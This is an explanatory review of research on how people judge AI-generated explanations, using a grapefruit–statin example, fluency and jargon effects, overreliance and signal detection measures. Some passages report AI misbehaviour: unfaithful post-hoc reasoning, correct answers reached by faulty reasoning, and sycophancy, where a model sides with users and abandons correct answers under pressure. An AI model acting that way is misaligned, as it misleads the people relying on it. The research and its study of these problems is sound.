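# How users judge AI-generated explanations, and whether relying on them erodes the ability to check

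## What judging an explanation involves

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually answers a question in fluent prose and gives reasons, and the user has to judge both the answer and the reasons. An AI-generated explanation is the set of reasons that an assistant shows the user for its answer, whether or not they reflect how it reached that answer. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and philosophy study how well people tell good AI-generated explanations from bad ones, and whether relying on them leaves people less able to check an explanation or work one out themselves.

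A man who has just started taking simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, might ask an assistant why he should avoid grapefruit juice. The US Food and Drug Administration's consumer page *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* explains that the juice blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme in the small intestine that helps break down many drugs. More of the drug then enters the blood and stays in the body longer. With some statins, the excess raises the risk of liver and muscle damage that can lead to kidney failure. *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs*, a review, cites a trial in which grapefruit juice raised the peak level of simvastatin in the blood 15.6-fold and total exposure 9.1-fold.

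Suppose the assistant gives the right advice, to keep grapefruit juice away from the tablets, but explains that the acid in the juice dissolves them too fast. The explanation is clear and sounds like chemistry, but it is false, and the man will go wrong when he reasons from it. He will conclude that a glass at breakfast is harmless if he takes his tablet at night. But *Food–Drug Interactions with Fruit Juices* reports that compounds in the juice irreversibly destroy the intestinal enzyme, so the effect outlasts the juice. *Pharmacological Utilization of Bergamottin, Derived from Grapefruits, in Cancer Prevention and Therapy* reports that the effect of a single six-ounce glass lasts up to 24 hours. He will also avoid the wrong fruit. Pomegranate juice is acidic too but had no effect in the simvastatin trial, while the FDA says pomelos and Seville oranges might act as grapefruit does.

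### Four objects of judgement

The man might be judging any of four things, including whether the answer is correct (should he avoid the juice?) and whether the reasons are correct (is the acid or the enzyme responsible?).

He might also ask whether the reasons go deep enough to support new inferences. If the assistant had written only that grapefruit interferes with the way the body handles the drug, that would have been true, but he could have inferred nothing from it about pomelos or timing. He might still have felt that he understood, because people can have that feeling without understanding. The enzyme account does support inferences. For instance, people differ in how much of the enzyme they have, so the same glass may affect two patients differently. But an explanation can always go deeper, and whether it is deep enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Grapefruit juice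 has the opposite effect on fexofenadine, an allergy drug, because it acts on the transporter proteins that help move the drug into cells, so less of the drug reaches the blood. Someone who understood the enzyme perfectly but knew nothing else would predict the wrong effect.

Finally, he might ask whether the model actually used these reasons. The large language model behind an assistant generates text from patterns it learned from other text. It may have produced the warning because so many leaflets mention statins and grapefruit together, and added the enzyme explanation only afterwards. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what determined the output. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a model's step-by-step explanation can be unfaithful. This may not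 matter for the man with the tablets if he can confirm the enzyme explanation elsewhere, because the argument then supports the advice however the model produced it. Faithfulness starts to matter when he cannot check the explanation and takes its orderly reasons as a sign that the assistant worked the answer out.

Right answers with wrong reasons are common enough to measure, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct final answers came with reasoning that scored below the study's pass mark. The study used its own scoring method, and the models are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant does the same.

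Tests with fixed options make it easier to see how a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that reason incorrectly but still guess the right option, sometimes before writing any reasoning. On one set of true/false questions, this pattern accounted for about 96% of the faulty outputs of Gemma, a Google model. More rarely, in about 1% of faulty outputs, a slightly wrong calculation landed close enough to the right option. Suppose a question asks for the chance of rolling at least one six with two dice, and the options are 0.17, 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69. Adding 1/6 and 1/6 gives 0.33, which is closest to the correct option, 0.31 (11/36). With six dice, the same method gives a probability of 1, but the true chance is about 0.67.

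*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested language models on two engineering tasks. In compiler optimisation, which means choosing how to translate a program into faster machine code, the models often chose actions that worked but misidentified why. Successful actions were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. In hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting the settings that govern how a machine-learning model trains, correct diagnoses were 30 points more common than successful fixes. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the study covered only two tasks and the 61-point difference between them has a confidence interval of 33 to 91. But the results are a reason not to treat a good outcome as proof that the accompanying explanation is correct.

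### The forms in which explanations reach users

A model may write the text that accompanies an answer either before or after the answer itself. A post-hoc justification is an argument that the model writes afterwards to support its answer. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that it writes beforehand, which can run to many pages. Users may see the trace in full, in summary or not at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, gives access to the trace itself.

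Palod and colleagues warn against reading a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, even though the trace comes first. They cite experiments in which traces led to correct answers without having to mean anything to a human reader. A summary of a trace is one step further removed from the model's work. In their own study, R1 produced the answers, a second model (GPT-4o-mini) summarized R1's traces, and a third (DeepSeek V3) wrote justifications for R1's answers. The reasons in those justifications cannot have been a record of R1's work, since R1 did not write them, and participants who saw only an answer and its justification could not have known this.

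Lim and colleagues distinguish the trace from what they call its representation, the form in which the user sees it. The same solution can appear as a series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, a list of smaller problems, or the majority result of several attempts with a score for how much they agreed. The layout may make a mistake easier or harder to find, but it doesn't change whether the reasoning is correct.

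### Checking the content, or going by outward signs

One way to judge an explanation is to check its content. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of tools for finding errors in reasoning traces, describes how people do this without such tools. Some looked first at whether the plan was reasonable, others went straight to the key assumptions or results, and one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. They searched the web and compared the steps with what they already knew. They complained that the traces were too long and had no summary, and that self-corrections made it hard to see which premise led to which conclusion.

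Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader find out whether the answer is correct. An explanation that names the enzyme CYP3A4 is easy to verify, because the reader can ask a pharmacist or do a quick search. A reasoning trace of several thousand words may contain the same fact but be harder to verify in practice.

The other way is to go by outward signs, such as a confident tone, a list of sources or the reputation of the company. Often the user has little else to go on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) considers a layman in a similar position, who has not carried out the inquiry behind a claim, is not competent to do so, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layman can still rationally believe the claim if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, he argues, most of what anyone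 believes in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. He adds that a patient who reads up a little and then diagnoses himself ends up with a cruder and less reliable belief than one who defers to a doctor.

Hardwig's defence of deferring to experts depends on a condition that is harder to meet with AI assistants. The layman must have reasons to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Those reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself, and the chain of deference has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. A cardiologist's training and the word of other physicians supply such reasons. With an assistant, the user may know only that this kind of text usually comes from someone who has done the work, and a language model can produce it whether or not the work has been done.

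Hardwig mostly set aside the practical problem of identifying the real experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addresses it by asking how a novice, while remaining a novice, can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

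An assistant supplies arguments more freely than any other evidence. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can assess, and esoteric ones, whose truth he can't. A novice who can assess the premises and see that they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. Most of the premises will be esoteric, so he may have to settle for indirect justification, which means inferring how much the expert knows from how the expert argues. Goldman's main example is a debate in which one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never offers a rebuttal. Goldman considers quickness and smoothness much weaker signs of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can have them too.

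Someone who asks a single assistant usually has no debate to watch, and so is left to judge the explanation by how smoothly it reads. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) shows how unreliable that can be. In its experiment, language models took a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage to the questions cut the models' chance of a correct answer from 0.622 to 0.491, but the form of the responses stayed intact, so a reader who judged by form alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

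A user might ask a second assistant, and Goldman's analysis of agreement shows when that helps. Suppose a source asserts a certain kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Because the source is twice as likely to assert the claim if it is true, its assertion moves a reader from even odds to 2 to 1. A second source with the same figures doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, if it reached its view independently. But if it is just as likely to echo the first source when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many such sources there are. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. Two assistants that learned from much the same web pages probably fall somewhere between independence and echoing.

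Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the best evidence a novice can get, because claims that only experts can assess at first may later become checkable by anyone. Hardly anyone can calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day everyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a user can run code that an assistant wrote to see whether it works. The man with the statin may never get such feedback, because he could ignore the advice for months and notice nothing. A good track record also doesn't show that the explanations were sound, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse correctly and still explain it wrongly.

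### Reliance, and the ability that remains without it

Judging an assistant's output is separate from relying on it, which means accepting it or acting on it. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people can also rely on a system to save time or effort, not only because they trust it. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, or delegating a task the assistant can't do well enough. Their examples include the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, perhaps because the assistant made an earlier error or the user overestimates their own ability.

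These definitions depend on what counts as the output. The man who accepts the acid story has accepted a right answer and a wrong reason, so he counts as a success if an experiment scores only answers, but as a case of over-reliance if it scores reasons.

Two further terms describe how well people judge. Discrimination is how well a person's judgements separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is distinct from response bias, a general tendency to say "correct" whatever the output. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. A person can be well calibrated without discriminating well. Someone who is 80% sure of each of fifty answers, forty of which are right, is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

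Unaided performance, meaning what a person achieves without an assistant, is the measure of whether reliance changes people. It can suffer because someone loses a skill, never forms it, or has it but does not bother to use it. Avoiding over-reliance does not rule out any of these. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system's work for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A person could accept only correct explanations for years and still be unable to tell, without the assistant, whether a pomelo is safe.

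## Why an explanation seems correct or deep

Readers who cannot check an explanation still have to judge it. They may go by how smoothly it reads, how much detail it gives, whether it uses technical words, how confidently it is worded, or whether it matches what they already thought. They may also go by their sense of having understood it.

An outward sign, such as fluency or detail, helps the reader to the extent that it accompanies right explanations more often than wrong ones. The same is true of the sources in Goldman's analysis of agreement. Suppose that, among human authors in some field, 90% of right explanations are fluent and detailed but only 30% of wrong ones are. A reader who sees that one of these explanations is fluent and detailed should triple the odds that it is right. If a language model writes 90% of both its right and its wrong explanations that way, the reader should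 not change the odds.

### Outward signs of quality

When clear writing depends on clear thinking, how easily an explanation reads is a fair guide to whether it is correct. A student who has confused stomach acid with the gut enzyme that grapefruit blocks will often write a confused explanation. But readers respond to ease of reading even when it doesn't depend on the author's understanding. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true.

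A language model learns to write fluently about everything, so its prose stays fluent even when it lacks the facts. In the economics exam described earlier, a misleading passage made the models' answers less accurate but left their form intact. Readers could try to discount fluency in machine-written text, but they may not know a machine wrote it if they get it second-hand. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants began with wrong ideas about the style and readability of machine text. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

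Length and detail are a reasonable sign of a human author's knowledge, because they take work and every specific claim could be shown to be wrong. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people judged longer explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result for language models. Longer explanations made users more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

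Readers have a reason to trust a detailed explanation less, because each added detail could be wrong. If an explanation has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A model can also add detail without looking anything up. Detail is still valuable to a reader who checks it, but a reader learns very little from just seeing the name of an enzyme such as CYP3A4.

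Technical vocabulary has a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychological phenomena. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one merely restated the phenomenon, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The researchers then made a second version of both explanations by adding the same statement, that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This statement explained nothing in either case.

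Untrained adults, students in a neuroscience course and experts all rated good explanations above bad ones. But the untrained adults and the students found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect was largest for bad explanations. The experts did not find explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, and they rated good ones lower when it was added. The students' results suggest that a little background may not protect a reader.

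In the 2015 follow-up, a plain mention of the brain worked as well as neuroscientific terms, which suggests that people respond to any hint of a lower-level mechanism rather than to the jargon itself. Numbers may have a similar effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. A person who uses a term like "CYP3A4" correctly is likely to have some training in pharmacology. But a language model can produce the term because it often appears near "grapefruit" in training data, and it can supply "gastric pH" just as easily for the false explanation about acid.

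People's confidence is informative partly because they lose credibility when they are confidently wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken testimony. After the error, a hesitant witness could even seem more credible than a confident one. A doctor who is often confidently wrong will eventually lose patients. An AI assistant faces no such consequence within a conversation, and most users never find out how often its confident statements are wrong. Its confidence could still be a good guide if somebody had measured it against its accuracy on similar questions, but a firm tone doesn't show that anyone has. The tone may also affect readers' confidence in their own judgement. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues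 in which participants' self-confidence followed an AI system's expressed confidence and stayed raised after the system was gone.

### Agreement with the reader

An explanation that agrees with the reader is weaker evidence that the reader is right when the agreement isn't independent. If a man tells a pharmacist his theory about grapefruit and she nods, she may only be busy or polite. An AI assistant has usually read the user's view before it answers, and language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

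Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how often GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sides with the user. On three sets of two-option questions, the model with no special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also gave it 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from either side. In a quarter of them, it told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Users can learn little from such a verdict about who was at fault, because it partly reflects how they described the conflict. They would learn more by asking before they give their own view.

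Naveed and Fain then wrote instructions for three more versions of the model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, a mildly flattering one to validate the user and criticize gently, and a strongly flattering one to agree even at the expense of the facts. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions, but their performance differed on a second set of questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

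The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to one of the versions and had them discuss three topics with it: content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the assistant on five-point scales.

| Version of the assistant | Correct, general knowledge | Correct after repeated challenge | Respect, compared with accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with accurate version |
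|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and they trusted it less than the version with no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). Extra flattery did not raise ratings above that version's, perhaps because it was already so agreeable. Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

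The ratings show that people can find an assistant less trustworthy even when it is harder to talk out of a correct answer. This is a problem for anyone who uses approval to measure quality, including developers who train models on people's preferences. The ratings don't show that people prefer false answers, because the discussion topics had no right answers and the accuracy figures come from separate tests that the participants never saw. Naveed and Fain also point out that they varied agreement and tone together, so participants may have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone.

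Approval did not correspond to the quality of people's work either. In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using the assistant's feedback. Another language model rated the final drafts about equally good, whichever version of the assistant people had used. The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

### Simple and broad explanations

Readers also respond to the content of an explanation, even when they cannot check it. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, told people about an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two other diseases had each caused one. People preferred the single disease when the explanations did not otherwise differ.

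The preference for explanations with fewer causes is often sound. Suppose an alien's symptoms could be explained by one disease or by two others together. If each disease independently affects 1 alien in 100, then 1 in 100 has the single disease, but only 1 in 10,000 has both of the others. If the single disease instead affects only 1 in 100,000, the pair is ten times as likely. Lombrozo found that people who received such frequencies still needed disproportionate evidence before they favoured the two-cause explanation. Some who chose the simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. However, people could overcome the preference when the frequencies clearly favoured two causes.

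In a later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), Lombrozo argues that people also favour explanations that cover many cases, and that trying to explain something leads them to look for broad patterns. This usually helps them learn, but it can hurt when a pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that people prompted to explain were worse at learning categories with exceptions, because they overgeneralized.

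The false story about grapefruit is simple and broad, because it has one familiar cause, acid, and seems to apply to every sour drink and every tablet. The true account involves an enzyme, a class of compounds that destroys it, and a list of the drugs that depend on it, and the effect reverses for fexofenadine. A reader who chose by simplicity and breadth would therefore choose the false story. But a broad claim also makes more predictions, so a reader who tests some of them has more chances to find it wrong.

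### The illusion of explanatory depth

Readers can also ask themselves whether they now understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, tested how reliable people's answers to that question are. Participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of what someone at the bottom, middle and top would know about a device. They then used it to rate how well they understood a long list of everyday objects, such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks.

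After people had rated how well they understood various devices, Rozenblit and Keil asked them to write a full, step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked and to rate their understanding again. The researchers then asked a question that people could answer well only if they knew the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to forward flight, and asked for another rating. Ratings fell once people had tried to write the explanation. Many had assumed that they knew how a zipper worked until they had to say what the slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil called this belief that we understand how things work in more detail than we do the illusion of explanatory depth.

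General overconfidence does not account for the result, because the drop was much smaller when people rated their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and there was little or none for procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons why explanations are different. When people look at a device, they can work out much of how it operates from its visible parts, and they mistake this for knowledge they already had. They may also mistake knowing what a part is for with knowing how it works. It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas people know at once when they can't name a capital. People also seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few chances to discover gaps in their understanding.

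At the end of the procedure, participants read an expert's description of the device and rated their understanding again. The ratings went back up, which helped the researchers show that people had not simply lost confidence in everything. The participants may well have learned something, but they didn't try to write the explanation again. Someone who has just read an assistant's answer is in the same position. He has read a good account and feels that he follows it, but he hasn't yet tried to produce one.

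Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked whether access to information can create a feeling of understanding without any learning. One group looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and another group answered without the internet. Both then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. The gap remained when the other group read the same material without searching for it, and it appeared even when the searches found no answer. The researchers concluded that people confuse what they can look up with what they know.

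Searching seems to matter, since people whom the researchers sent straight to a specific page did not show the increase in confidence. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, replicated the main result and found that people who only saw a list of search results with short previews before reading an explanation became as confident as people who had searched themselves. The previews may make the material feel familiar when people read it in full. An assistant usually gives one answer with no list of previews, so the effect may not carry over from search engines to chat.

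### How people rate explanations written by AI

Studies of AI-generated explanations often ask people only how well they understood. Truss and colleagues ran a careful experiment of this kind with 128 people. They used charts that show how much each piece of input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction, or how the model behaves overall. Such charts are technically accurate but hard to read. Each participant saw charts from seven decision scenarios, some alone and some with a text about them written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

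With the text, ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and ratings of trust by 0.26. The increase appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people who had seen few such charts before. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better. Truss and colleagues call their measure "perceived understanding" and acknowledge that the design cannot objectively measure what people had in mind. The text probably helped some people read the charts, but an equally clear, incorrect explanation might also have raised the ratings.

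In *Flawed but Memorable*, Bernstein and Sibia (2026) looked more closely at how people judge explanations. Ten students who had finished a second university programming course read AI-generated explanations of two ideas from it, linked lists and recursion. A linked list is a chain of items in which each item records where to find the next. In recursion, a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it, until it reaches a case simple enough to answer directly. For each idea, each student saw a plain technical explanation and an analogy built on one of their own interests, such as Sudoku, baking or a video game.

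Most of the students found the analogies more engaging or more memorable. Some trusted an analogy more because it fitted their interests, while others examined it harder for the same reason. Students who knew the source of the comparison deeply found structural flaws that nobody could have found without that knowledge. Filling in a Sudoku one cell at a time matches recursion well because the puzzle has to shrink and the process has to end, which analogies from other interests did not guarantee.

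These students had already learned the concepts, so they could check whether each analogy fit. A beginner can't, because they understand at most the thing the concept is being compared to. A beginner told that a variable is like a box, for instance, might think it can hold several values at once. The study had only ten volunteers, so it cannot show how common any of this is, and its analogies differed from the plain explanations in format as well as in personal appeal. Bernstein and Sibia also describe an earlier classroom study in which a teacher's short analogies reliably improved performance on only one topic, recursion, and the gain did not last until later exams.

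### Scores and self-estimates with an assistant

The study cited most often for the claim that AI inflates self-assessment is Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. Participants solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each problem. At the end they estimated how many they had got right, and the study compared this estimate with their actual score.

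In the first experiment, 246 people using an AI assistant solved about 13 problems on average but estimated they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study by other researchers averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI, so the assistant seems to have helped. The second experiment added a group without AI and offered money for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate |
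|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The last row shows that people without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people with it. Yet Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimation to AI in its title, and Koch writes that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI assistance. The first experiment partly supported that reading, because its participants showed more bias than the people in the earlier study. But the second experiment had its own comparison group, working under the same conditions, and the difference disappeared. Overall, ChatGPT seems to have raised people's scores and left their overestimation about the same.

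ChatGPT also did not make people worse at sensing which of their answers were right. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without. Both groups did poorly, since chance would be 50%.

The two groups may still be making different mistakes. People who work alone misjudge their own reasoning, while those who copy answers from ChatGPT misjudge ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, such as by pasting in the question and taking the answer. On average, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own, but it actually solved 13.65. They seem to have estimated their own scores by slightly lowering their estimate of ChatGPT's. If the assistant had actually solved 17 problems, the same reliance and trust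 would have produced nearly perfect self-estimates without improving participants' understanding of the problems.

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. In Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model, it was present among people without AI and absent among people with it. Its absence may not mean that people judged themselves better, since scores with ChatGPT also varied less from person to person, presumably because so many of the answers came from the same source. Fernandes and colleagues allow that AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware. They also found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate themselves more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and the knowledge was self-reported.

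People can also underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared the predicted and actual scores of 704 people, in five groups, on a final test marked out of six. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI with no added features. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Whether people guess too high or too low seems to depend on the test, and neither study gives good evidence that AI changes the size of the error.

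### How to test for understanding

People who rate their own understanding highly may be right, including those who read the AI text beside the charts. Even the participants who overestimated their LSAT scores may have learned something about logical reasoning from ChatGPT's answers. The experiment could not show whether they did, because both the actual and estimated scores were for work done with ChatGPT.

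One way to test whether someone understands an explanation is to put it away and ask them to write it out, as Rozenblit and Keil did. This quickly exposes someone who has only followed along. But a person with a good memory can repeat that grapefruit blocks CYP3A4 without being able to use the fact, and a person who understands a zipper may be bad at describing one.

Repeating an explanation helps less with a problem that differs from the one it covers. The new problem tests understanding only if a right and a wrong understanding lead to different answers. Asking the man taking the statin whether he may drink grapefruit juice doesn't test his understanding, because the answer is no under both the acid explanation and the enzyme explanation. Asking whether he can safely drink the juice at breakfast and take the tablet at night does, because the two explanations lead to different answers.

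The same can be done for recursion. A standard exercise is a function that computes factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for 4. The function multiplies a number by the factorial of the number below it and stops when it reaches 0. A student who has read a pleasant analogy about tasks that get smaller will say, correctly, that the function calls itself until it reaches the simplest case. The teacher can then ask what happens if someone enters −1. The function calls itself with −2, then −3, and never reaches 0, so it continues until the computer stops it with an error. A student who learned from the analogy only that the tasks always run out will expect an answer.

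## How to measure whether users can tell right from wrong

To measure how well people judge an assistant's output, researchers show them a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. The researchers have to know the correct answers beforehand, so many of these experiments use exam questions, quizzes or labelled reviews. Each judgement has one of four outcomes, since a person can accept a right answer, reject a right answer, accept a wrong answer or reject a wrong answer.

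| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarize the table. H (for "hits") is the share of right outputs that the user accepts, and F (for "false acceptances") is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Neither rate alone can show whether a user can tell right from wrong, since a user who accepts everything has a perfect H of 1 and a user who rejects everything has a perfect F of 0.

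Some studies report how often people agree with the AI, which combines their acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers into one rate. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100. One user accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, while another accepts 78 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the assistant 80% of the time, but the first user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and so isn't telling them apart.

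The share of correct judgements separates these two users (68% against 96%), but someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 8 reported agreement. They argue that neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

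Scores that pool right and wrong advice have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against treating the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a user becomes five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, they will on average accept four more right answers and one more wrong one, which raises the score by three points.

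### Discrimination and response bias

Psychologists separate discrimination from response bias with signal detection theory. It assumes that each output gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some wrong outputs give a stronger impression than some right ones. The user accepts an output when the impression exceeds a threshold.

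The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, in standard deviations. The measure of bias, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, researchers can calculate both from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means the user leans towards rejecting them.

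Users who are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can catch different shares of the errors. Suppose one user accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a second accepts 69% and 31%, and a third accepts 50% and 16%. All three have a d′ of about 1, but their values of c are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The first catches half of the errors and the third catches 84%. A warning label that made the first user respond like the third would cut over-reliance by two-thirds without improving that user's ability to tell right from wrong.

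The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each person judges only a few items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones. It used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. A person who accepts all four right answers then has an H of 4.5/5, or 0.9. The paper expresses bias as β, which equals e raised to the power c × d′.

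### Measures based on confidence

A yes-or-no judgement doesn't record how sure the user was. If users instead state the probability that each answer is right, researchers can measure discrimination without choosing a threshold. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a user is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a user gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher number in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1. The figures of 62% and 61% from the law-school experiment by Fernandes and colleagues are the same measure, applied to people's confidence in their own answers.

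Calibration needs a separate measure. To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, researchers sort the judgements into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%. In each bin they find the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of judgements in it:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |average confidence − share right|

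Someone who is equally sure of every answer can be perfectly calibrated (an ECE of 0), as in the earlier example of fifty answers, but their AUC is no better than chance. Someone who gives every right answer 95% confidence and every wrong one 85% has a perfect AUC of 1, but if half the answers are wrong, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.85, which average to an ECE of 0.45. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident.

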